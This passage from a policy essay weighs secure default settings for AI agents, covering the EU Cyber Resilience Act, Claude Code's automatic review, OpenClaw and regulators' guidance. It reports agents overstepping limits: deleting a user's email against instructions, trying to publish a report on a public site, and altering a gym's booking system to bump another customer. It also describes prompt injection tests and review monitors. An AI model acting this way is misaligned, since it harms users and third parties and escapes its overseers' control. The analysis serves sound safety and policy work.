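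The case for intervention is also unusually strong because most of the harm from insecure devices falls on people other than the buyer. A buyer has little reason to pay more for a camera that is less likely to be used in an attack on someone else's website, so competition alone would not fix the problem.

Few agent settings have all these advantages. The closest match is a control page through which an agent accepts commands from the internet. A law could require a login there, and an inspector could check for it in minutes. Limits on what an agent may read or send are harder to mandate, because they remove something the user may want and the right limit depends on the task. Like the password rules, though, they would also protect third parties.

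### Microsoft's change to macros

Microsoft's restriction on Office macros is better evidence of what happens when a company tightens a security setting, though no law required it. A macro is a small program stored inside a document. For years, criminals emailed documents with harmful macros and persuaded people to run them. Office already kept macros off by default, but users could turn them on with one click of an "Enable Content" button in a yellow bar.

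In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would show a red warning bar without the "Enable Content" button on documents from the internet that contain macros. Users who still want to run the macros have to unblock the file in its properties. Macros were already off by default, and Microsoft changed only how users turn them on.

The email security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns that used Windows shortcuts and container files, which hold other files, rose by nearly 175%. Windows marks downloads as coming from the internet, and Office uses that mark to decide what to block. Documents inside some containers did not carry the mark, so attackers could use those containers to avoid the new restriction. Some attackers later moved to OneNote files, which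 Microsoft restricted in 2023.

The red bar cannot account for all of the 66% decline. Microsoft introduced it gradually from April 2022, paused the rollout in July after complaints from users, and resumed later that month, so most of the decline came before most people had it. Attackers seem to have reacted partly to the announcement. Microsoft also disabled an older type of Excel macro during the same period. Proofpoint counted attacks rather than victims, so its figures do not show how many people the change protected.

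Even so, the change suggests that removing a one-click way to override a default can matter as much as the default itself. A similar step for agents would be to leave "Always allow" off the card where a user approves a single action. Attackers would adapt here too. If agents could not send email by default, a prompt injection might tell an agent to put stolen text into the address of a web page it visits. A rule that limited every way data can leave would be harder to evade than one that covered only email, but it would also block more ordinary work.

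### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The password laws deal with one known weakness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its essential requirements include a "secure by default configuration", with the option to reset the product to its original state.

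The requirement holds only "where applicable" and depends on the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks. A manufacturer and a business customer may also agree to depart from it for a tailor-made product, but this exception is narrow. Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a compliance vendor's paraphrase of answers from the European Commission, explains that a customer-management platform sold to many businesses does not become tailor-made because some of them add plugins. An ordinary workplace agent with a few custom connections would presumably not qualify either, although the customer's administrator could still change its settings after delivery.

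Sorena also holds that a default must be secure for the product's intended and reasonably foreseeable use, but need not be the most restrictive one technically possible.

Other parts of the Act are more specific. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default with an easy way to opt out. Products must also record security-related activity, such as access to data, unless the user opts out. For an agent, that could mean logging the files it opened and the changes it made. An inspector could check either setting without first deciding what "secure" means.

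The Act has been in force since December 2024, but the duty to ship secure defaults does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gives 11 December 2027 as the start of the main obligations. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 2027, manufacturers that breach the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

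### The supporting standards in late 2026

European standards bodies are writing detailed standards that would define a secure default for manufacturers. A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reports that the journal had cited none by that date.

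The first supporting standard came out on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets general principles for managing security from design to the end of support, and more than 30 others are in preparation. Standards for some product categories are further along. Poireault (2026) reports in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI, one of the standards bodies, opened the approval process for 17 drafts in August.

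The general standard on product properties, which include secure defaults, is due much later. CRA Guide gives its deadline as 30 October 2027, six weeks before manufacturers have to comply. A draft amendment in July 2026 moved several other deadlines back by two months but did not change this one, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. Until then, manufacturers can consult the *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has a chapter on least privilege, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

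### Which agents the Act reaches

The Commission's guidance of July 2026 explains which software the Act covers, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Under the guidance, coverage depends mainly on where the software runs. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, programs and browser extensions that people install on their own devices are products under the Act, while a web application used only through a browser generally is not.

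A commercial coding agent that a programmer downloads is therefore covered, even if the download is free. The Commission has not said how this applies to the AI model behind the agent, which often runs on the maker's servers. The Act treats remote processing as part of the product if the maker designed the software or had it designed, and if the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A maker's own model seems to meet both conditions. A model that another company developed independently probably falls outside the product, but the agent's maker would still have to consider the risks of relying on it.

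An agent built into an operating system is part of a product that the Act clearly covers. Operating systems belong to a class of "important" products that face stricter checks. A product's class depends on its core functionality, and the agent would probably count as a secondary function. A standard for operating systems may cover only their core functionality. In that case, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the manufacturer must take additional measures against risks from the other functions. Modules sold or licensed separately count as separate products, so an agent offered as a paid add-on might need its own assessment.

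A purely cloud-hosted agent, used only in a browser, is outside the Act. Larger cloud providers have security duties under a separate directive, but these concern their own networks and services, not the settings a customer first sees. Many services are not purely cloud-hosted. For example, someone might open an OpenAI dot in the ChatGPT phone app, which is an installed product. The Act's recitals treat a database or interface run by a mobile app's developer as part of the product if the app needs it. By the same logic, the dot's cloud computer is probably covered when the app depends on it. If OpenAI offered the dot only through a website, it probably would not be covered, even though the security risk to the user's inbox would be the same.

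Non-commercial open-source software is also outside the main duties. Publishing code in a public repository does not count as placing it on the market, and neither does accepting donations without seeking a profit. The main duties do apply if the developer charges for the software, uses it to make money from other services, or requires personal data for purposes beyond security and compatibility. A foundation or company that supports an open-source project intended for commercial use may have lighter duties as a "steward". An individual who gives away an agent has no duties, but a company that builds the agent's code into a commercial product becomes responsible for the security of the whole product. Privacy by default leaves a similar gap for agents that people run at home, so neither law guarantees that these agents start with safe settings.

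### What a secure default would mean for an agent

No official text yet explains whether a covered agent must ask before it acts, run in a sandbox or start without access to email, but the Act's wording supports a fairly demanding interpretation. Orrick notes that manufacturers must judge risk against the level of security the law requires, not against their own risk tolerance or costs. If they can't reduce a risk enough by other means, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Prompt injection is a security risk, so an authority could reasonably conclude that an agent should not start with all three parts of the "lethal trifecta".

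A maker could argue, as it could under the GDPR, that its agent is meant to work alone across a user's accounts and that the default must suit that purpose. The Act also deals only with security, so it would do less about an agent that booked the wrong table because it misinterpreted its user's request.

The Cyber Resilience Act also sets no general limit on how users can switch away from a secure default. A maker could ship an agent with bypass mode off, then offer to turn it on with one click whenever a task stalled. Macros worked in much the same way before Microsoft removed the button that enabled them.

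The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats all copies of a downloadable program as reaching the market when the maker first offers that version. An agent released before December 2027 could therefore stay outside the secure-default duty until its maker substantially modified it. An update that opened new data flows or outside connections could count as such a modification if it created risks that the original assessment had not foreseen. Agents change often, so many would probably come under the duty fairly soon, but the maker would be the first to judge when that happened.

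The Act also bars national governments from imposing extra cybersecurity requirements as a condition of sale on the matters it covers. A German law requiring agents within the Act's scope to ship with email sending switched off, purely for security, would probably conflict with it. Companies and public bodies can still demand that setting in the agents they buy.

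## Claude Code: from asking first to automatic review

The Cyber Resilience Act leaves open whether an agent must ask before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) on a programmer's machine. By default, it originally asked for approval before each file change and each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called that default "purposefully conservative". In August 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a less restrictive default that it considers safer, and published an unusual amount of data to explain why.

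### How the default changed

On 24 March 2026 Anthropic introduced automatic review, which it calls auto mode, as a trial for customers on its Team plan. A separate AI model checks proposed actions and allows or blocks them, so the user sees few permission prompts. All users could turn it on from 10 July. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. In late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

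Business customers got the new default later, so that their administrators had time to review the change. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* now lists automatic review as the starting mode on every plan in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this on 12 November. Organisations set up to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in the mode that prompts for approval. Scripted runs also start in that mode. Nobody is there to answer the prompts, so an action that needs approval fails unless someone has allowed it in advance.

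| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (the old default) | Reading project files and running read-only commands | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the project folder | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Research for a proposed plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
| Auto (the new default) | Whatever automatic review allows | Automatic review blocks it |
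| Don't ask | Read-only work and actions the user has allowed in advance | Claude Code refuses without asking |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | A few extreme actions still bring a prompt or a refusal |

A prompt about a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user can leave the restrictive Manual mode as easily as approve one command. Bypass mode is harder to reach, because users have to enable it when they start the program or in their own settings. A project's settings file cannot turn on auto or bypass mode, which should stop people from inheriting loose settings when they open a stranger's project.

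Anthropic was more restrained than the overdraft banks in asking people to switch. Users who had already chosen a different default might be asked once whether to switch to automatic review, and those who declined kept their setting. Administrators can also fix the starting mode for their organisation or turn automatic review off.

### What automatic review checks

Claude Code applies the user's own rules first. These can tell it to always allow, ask about or refuse certain actions, but automatic review sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Claude Code can mostly read files and edit those in the project folder without review, since programmers can usually undo such edits. The review model judges most other actions.

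Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-step automatic review. A quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower one re-examines whatever the first flags. The reviewing model compares the action with what the user asked for, and it does not see the agent's own explanations, which might sway it. By default it blocks actions such as destroying files that existed before the session, sending sensitive data to outside services and changing live systems. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to put a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The automatic review blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

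When automatic review blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, permission prompts resume. Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push", but these can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold.

### How people used the restrictive default

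According to Anthropic's August announcement, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The difference doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and someone who read every prompt carefully might also approve 97%. People may also reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

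By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which in practice permits almost anything. Either 48% or about 24% of active users had rules this broad, depending on whether Anthropic's percentages cover all active users or only those who had written a rule. Someone who had allowed all Python code was still using the restrictive default, but had removed much of its protection. Users also started 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode.

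People also loosened control as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who dislike the agent presumably give up long before their 750th session, so the two groups differ in more than experience.

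### What programmers report about their own decisions

Usage records don't show what people were thinking when they answered a permission request. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

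The same respondents were much stricter about some kinds of access. About 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, 59% ruled out email or other personal information, and 56% ruled out administrator rights. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing to grant permission to an agent in an isolated environment. This suggests that programmers would tolerate a default that withholds certain access much better than one that questions every command.

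These are statements by volunteers, and nobody checked them against what the volunteers did. The researchers found many of the volunteers through professional contacts and online forums. The answers about email also come from people who use agents to write software and have little reason to give an agent access to their inbox.

Salerno and colleagues warn agent makers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may come from fatigue or a deadline. An agent that gained wider access after its user clicked "yes" fifty times could be acting on consent the user never really gave.

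Some prompts also give too little information to help even an attentive user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Claude Code by default shows the raw command, which technical users can judge but most other people can't. ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus asked for permission without giving any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. Such reports come from people who noticed a problem, so they don't show how often approval goes wrong.

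Perplexity, which also makes agents, has drawn the same conclusion about prompts as Anthropic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that Perplexity calls approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

### The experiment with planted commands

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

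Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused just 6 that automatic review would have allowed, so using both together would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automatic review performed as well late in a session as it did early on.

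The 13.6% figure is probably too low for programmers working on their own projects. The testers had none of their own files to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Knowing they were being evaluated may also have made them more careful, which would have raised the figure. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, since the stakes stayed the same. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who finished sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random.

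The 89% may also overstate how well the software performs, because a clearly dangerous command in the middle of an ordinary task is probably easier for a model to detect than an agent that goes slightly too far while trying to help.

### When people do catch overreach

People paid closer attention in a smaller study by an outside researcher. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated personal agent. The agent took 18 actions over an imaginary day, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

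Yan's participants had several advantages. The prompts described each action in plain language. The study took about 11 minutes, so few people would tire, and more than a third of the actions went too far, which gave participants frequent reminders to check. Some of the overreach was also fairly welcome. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not asked for, but only 12 let it read their bank transactions.

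A second group saw prompts only for the ten actions that a review model had referred to them, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of those, so fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful. In Claude Code, automatic review normally blocks a suspicious action instead of asking the user, so it depends less on the user's attention.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were then asked about. A law that required users to choose an agent's level of access during setup could produce the same result. Many people might pick "ask" because it sounds cautious,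 and then approve whatever the agent requests.

### Harm in real sessions, and the cases automatic review missed

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

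This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because Anthropic did not assign sessions to a mode at random. Automatic review was still optional, and Anthropic advises people to check actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions included more of the work that can damage a live database, which alone could explain the gap.

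The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the monitoring flagged automatic-review sessions more readily for minor problems, the percentage of those flagged sessions with serious harm would fall even with no change in the amount of serious harm. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions in each group or the share that its monitoring flagged.

An earlier test is less favourable to automatic review. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent tried to do more than an employee wanted, and found that automatic review missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the review model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

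In the same test, the quick first check alone missed only 6.6% of the cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer interruptions. A regulator that approved "automatic review" as a safe default would also have to decide how many errors of each kind to accept.

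Some of the 52 cases on which Anthropic tested the software were included because an employee had refused the action, so people had caught some of the dangers themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and recommended it mainly to people who would otherwise use bypass mode. By August it was claiming more broadly that automatic review matched or outperformed manual approval on every measure it had tested. Anthropic had strengthened the system in the meantime, but it was also now comparing the software with typical users instead of careful ones.

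### Outside tests and criticism

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it ran or commissioned all the tests behind the August change. It also has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without stopping. It reports that business customers who use automatic review submit about 25% more code changes. These customers chose the mode themselves, so they may have been more productive anyway.

Anthropic gave some of the testing to outside companies. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied simulated attacks. Anthropic strengthened automatic review against them, after which the share of the full set that the review missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review on, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using a similar mode in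 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has since updated that mode.

Automatic review accounts for little of the Claude result. In bypass mode, which lacks that protection, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves were already resisting almost all of them. There were only 72 distinct scenarios, so even a perfect score can't rule out that a few per cent of similar attacks would work.

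Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who have no ties to Anthropic, tested a different weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague tasks, such as clearing out old files without saying which ones. Automatic review failed to stop 81% of the actions that went too far. The researchers describe their tasks as a fundamentally different workload from the one behind Anthropic's 17%, so the two figures do not conflict.

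In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks in November to test Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese rival. They then added a sentence to each request stating its limits and had automatic review judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
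|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

Each system judged a different set of actions, so the table should not be read as a ranking. The Claude Code figure is also based on only 24 out-of-scope actions. Automatic review approved 13 of them at first, then 10 and 16 when Yang and colleagues repeated the test.

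The initial error rates are less alarming than they look, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke limits that nobody had stated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The benchmark counted only that user's files as in scope, but the agent also chose a colleague's. A review model cannot enforce a limit that is not in the material it sees. The user is often the only one who knows what they meant, which is the best argument for keeping people involved.

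Asking people to set limits at the start may make better use of that knowledge than asking about every command. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues wrote the limits from the correct answers, so real users would get worse results. But Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they pay more attention when an agent asks a substantial question before it begins.

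Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that approval fatigue is real and that automatic review is better than constant prompts. But he points out that automatic review still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

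### What rival coding agents do

Anthropic is no longer the only company whose coding agent has automatic review, as the tests of Codex and Qwen Code show. Rivals also limit what an agent can affect. Codex combines approval settings with a sandbox. According to Salerno and colleagues, GitHub's coding agent can save its work to a separate copy of a project but cannot put changes directly into the main version. Google's Gemini CLI includes an explanation of the risk in some prompts, which may help users who can't interpret a raw command.

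A law that required a prompt before every action would have prevented Anthropic from changing its default in August, and might have pushed GitHub and OpenAI to rely on users' attention as well. Anthropic advised against such a law in its February study, arguing that it would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has an interest in that conclusion, but Salerno's survey and the use of bypass mode support it for coding agents. Yan's results are a reason not to extend the conclusion to every agent, because people may handle a few clear questions about money or private data much better than a hundred about shell commands.

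The case against constant prompts doesn't extend to limiting access. Anthropic compared automatic review with people clicking through prompts and with no protection, but not with an agent that starts in a sandbox or without the passwords to live systems. Those limits are closer to what Willison recommends and to what many of the surveyed programmers say they want.

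## OpenClaw and what governments have asked of agents since

Anthropic could change the starting mode of Claude Code because it distributes the program and runs the model behind it. OpenClaw, a personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026, is open-source software, so anyone can copy, alter and share the code. People gave it access to their email, chats and files when authorities had barely begun to publish advice on agents. Authorities have since published a good deal, most of which favours restrictive settings, but very little of it is binding.

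### What OpenClaw could reach

According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and runs on its owner's computer, where it can act on its own initiative. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, lists functions that include reading and writing files, managing calendars, searching the web, and connecting to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. An OpenAI dot works on a separate computer, so its mistakes mostly affect the accounts the user has connected. A mistake by OpenClaw could also affect anything else on the owner's disk, such as tax records or family photographs.

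By April 2026 OpenClaw claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). Many installations would have had all three parts of the "lethal trifecta", because the agent received messages from strangers, could access private files, and could send replies.

### Protections that owners had to turn on

OpenClaw came with a sandbox, but it was off unless the owner turned it on. Without it, the agent ran commands directly on the owner's computer. Early versions also let owners run the gateway, which accepts commands for the agent, without a password. At the end of January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 installations reachable from the public internet. This is a count of exposed installations, not break-ins, and some of them would still have required a login.

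Some owners lost data without any attacker. In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, said OpenClaw had begun deleting her email although she had told it to check with her first. She said the agent lost that instruction when it condensed a long conversation. Anthropic acknowledges the same weakness in Claude Code. Khaleej Times reports that a security company spotted a dozen potentially dangerous actions by such systems, including deleting an inbox and sharing personal information.

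The OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records that malware stole OpenClaw configuration data containing credentials. Permission prompts don't protect against this, because a thief with the credentials can enter the accounts without using the agent. These reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody has published a count of the tasks that OpenClaw completed safely.

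The developers tightened two defaults in early 2026, according to the project's release notes. At the end of January they removed the option to run the control gateway without a password or token. In early March they made new installations start with messaging tools only, so owners had to add the tools for editing files and running commands. A release soon afterwards restored those tools for new installations.

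A login takes owners a moment and leaves the agent as useful as before, much like a unique password on a camera, but without file and command tools, OpenClaw could no longer do much of what people had installed it for. Unlike the overdraft banks, the developers had no fees to protect, yet they quickly gave up the stricter default. This suggests the usefulness of wide access can undermine a restrictive default even when nobody profits directly from the looser one.

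### Warnings from the Netherlands and Spain

On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned of "grote beveiligingsrisico's" (major security risks) in agents such as OpenClaw, but the warning imposed no new duties. An experimental agent with broad access to many apps can expose its owner to hijacked accounts and leaked data.

In the same month, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a much more detailed guide for organisations, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It applies privacy by default to agents. Under the guide, an agent should "collect only the data strictly necessary for the processing it supports", and organisations should avoid a "default memory" that keeps unnecessary data.

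The AEPD also recommends a "Rule of 2" as a minimum safeguard. The rule comes from browser security, and several authors, including some at Meta, have adapted it to agents. Under the rule, an agent should not have all three of these capabilities: processing unvetted information, reaching sensitive data, and acting automatically. An agent that answers email by itself and has unrestricted access to its user's files has all three, and the AEPD says this configuration "should not be allowed".

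An organisation can fix that configuration in several ways. It can let the agent read strangers' mail and sensitive files but have a person supervise every action that has an effect. It can let the agent act alone on sensitive data, as long as the information it works from is secure and reliable. Or it can let the agent answer strangers automatically but deny it access to sensitive and personal data.

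The AEPD's rule is broader than the "lethal trifecta", which requires a way to send data out. The AEPD counts changing the agent's own memory and copying sensitive information to another store inside the organisation as automatic actions, so an agent that cannot send data out could still break the rule. An inspector could check most of this from an agent's configuration, which makes the rule more useful to a legislator than a general duty to be careful.

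The rule's weak point is human supervision. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so an organisation could formally satisfy the rule by adding prompts that its staff click through. The AEPD seems aware of this, as it warns organisations against shifting responsibility for a badly designed system onto the person who supervises it.

The guide explains how the AEPD thinks organisations should meet their existing duties under the GDPR. It creates no new duties, but a company that ignored it would be taking a risk. It does not cover household use, such as running OpenClaw at home, and it gives no instructions to the volunteers who write OpenClaw's code.

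AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, published on 27 October 2026, gives individuals ten points of advice. It compares an agent with access to someone's email, files or payments to a key to much of their digital life. It advises people to let an agent read but require their approval before it changes or deletes anything, and to connect one folder or calendar instead of a whole account. It adds that accepting every permission out of tiredness is not the same as being in control.

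*AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) summarises the rest of the advice, which is to turn on confirmation before an agent sends, shares, deletes, pays or accepts terms, and to avoid "always allow". *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) also reports the advice against permanent authorisations. The AEPD also warns that users may be responsible for actions they authorised, and that their consent does not cover other people's data in their chats and contacts.

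The AEPD recommends minimum access "when the service lets you choose", which leaves users to find and change each setting themselves. Hennis also lists what the AEPD expects of providers, including understandable permissions, a way to stop the agent immediately, an activity history and "configurable confirmation for high-impact actions". A provider could offer all of these and still ship the agent with confirmation switched off. If people tend to keep defaults, those who follow the advice will mostly be people who were already careful.

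### What the cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that organisations adopt agentic AI while "never granting it broad or unrestricted access", and use it only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026), the US cyber agency that co-wrote the guidance, presented it as recommendations.

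Taken literally, the low-risk limit would rule out many uses that people buy agents for, since an ordinary work inbox contains sensitive material. The more detailed advice is easier to apply. The agencies want systems to be "fail-safe by default", meaning that an agent stops and refers the matter to a person when it is uncertain. They also want comprehensive logging by default. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and an agent should be unable to change its own permissions.

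One of their hypothetical examples shows why permissions should expire. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and checks its permissions only on the first day. Later an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Permissions that ended with each task would have given the attacker much less access.

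The agencies' list of actions that need approval is more debatable. It includes deleting critical records, resetting systems and "network egress", which means sending data out of a network. An agent that browses the web does this constantly, so a prompt each time would soon cause approval fatigue. An organisation could avoid that by approving certain destinations in advance. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, which is similar to the automatic review in Claude Code.

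The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended the advice to individuals on 11 August, after ABC News reported on an agent that had booked gym classes for its user. The agent altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The directorate advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions, especially those that may affect other users.

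The advice might not have helped, because booking a gym class sounds like a low-risk task. The user had presumably given the agent only the access a booking requires, and the gym's software let it do the rest. A default that limits an agent's access to its user's own accounts does little to protect the customer who lost the place. That customer needed a more secure booking system, or an agent that would not look for ways around the system's rules.

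### Singapore's checkpoints

IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, takes more account of approval fatigue in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026. It tells organisations to give an agent "only the minimum tools and data access needed" for its task. A coding assistant, for example, may not need to search the web if it already has the right documentation. For risky work such as running code, IMDA suggests a closed environment with limited data and network access.

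IMDA considers constant human oversight of every agent impractical at scale, so it asks organisations to choose when a person must approve an agent's actions. Its examples include editing sensitive data, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Users may also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain sum.

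IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear, and tells organisations to train the people who answer them and audit whether the oversight works. For a complex task, it may be more productive for the person to edit the agent's plan before work starts. This fits the evidence from Claude Code, whose users rejected far more plans than individual actions.

The regulator updated the framework on 20 May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes new best practices and case studies on topics including third-party agents and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

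### China's three classes of decision

China has gone further than the others in addressing which decisions an agent may make. On 8 May 2026, its internet regulator, main economic planning body and industry ministry jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines and notes that they also promote 19 kinds of use for agents, from scientific research to social governance.

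Item 6 of the Opinions calls for clear boundaries between "decisions reserved exclusively for users, decisions requiring user authorization, and autonomous agent decisions", in the translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

- **Decisions reserved for the user.** The agent may not take these even if the user would like it to. This is a ban on delegation, because the user has no setting to change. If payments fell into this class, an agent could fill a shopping basket but the user would have to make every purchase.
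- **Decisions that need authorisation.** The agent may take these once the user has allowed it, which makes this class the closest to a restrictive default. Item 6 does not specify whether one authorisation covers a single action, a whole task or everything until the user withdraws it. On the loosest reading, one click on "Always allow" would be enough, much as a single consent under the US overdraft rule covered every later payment.
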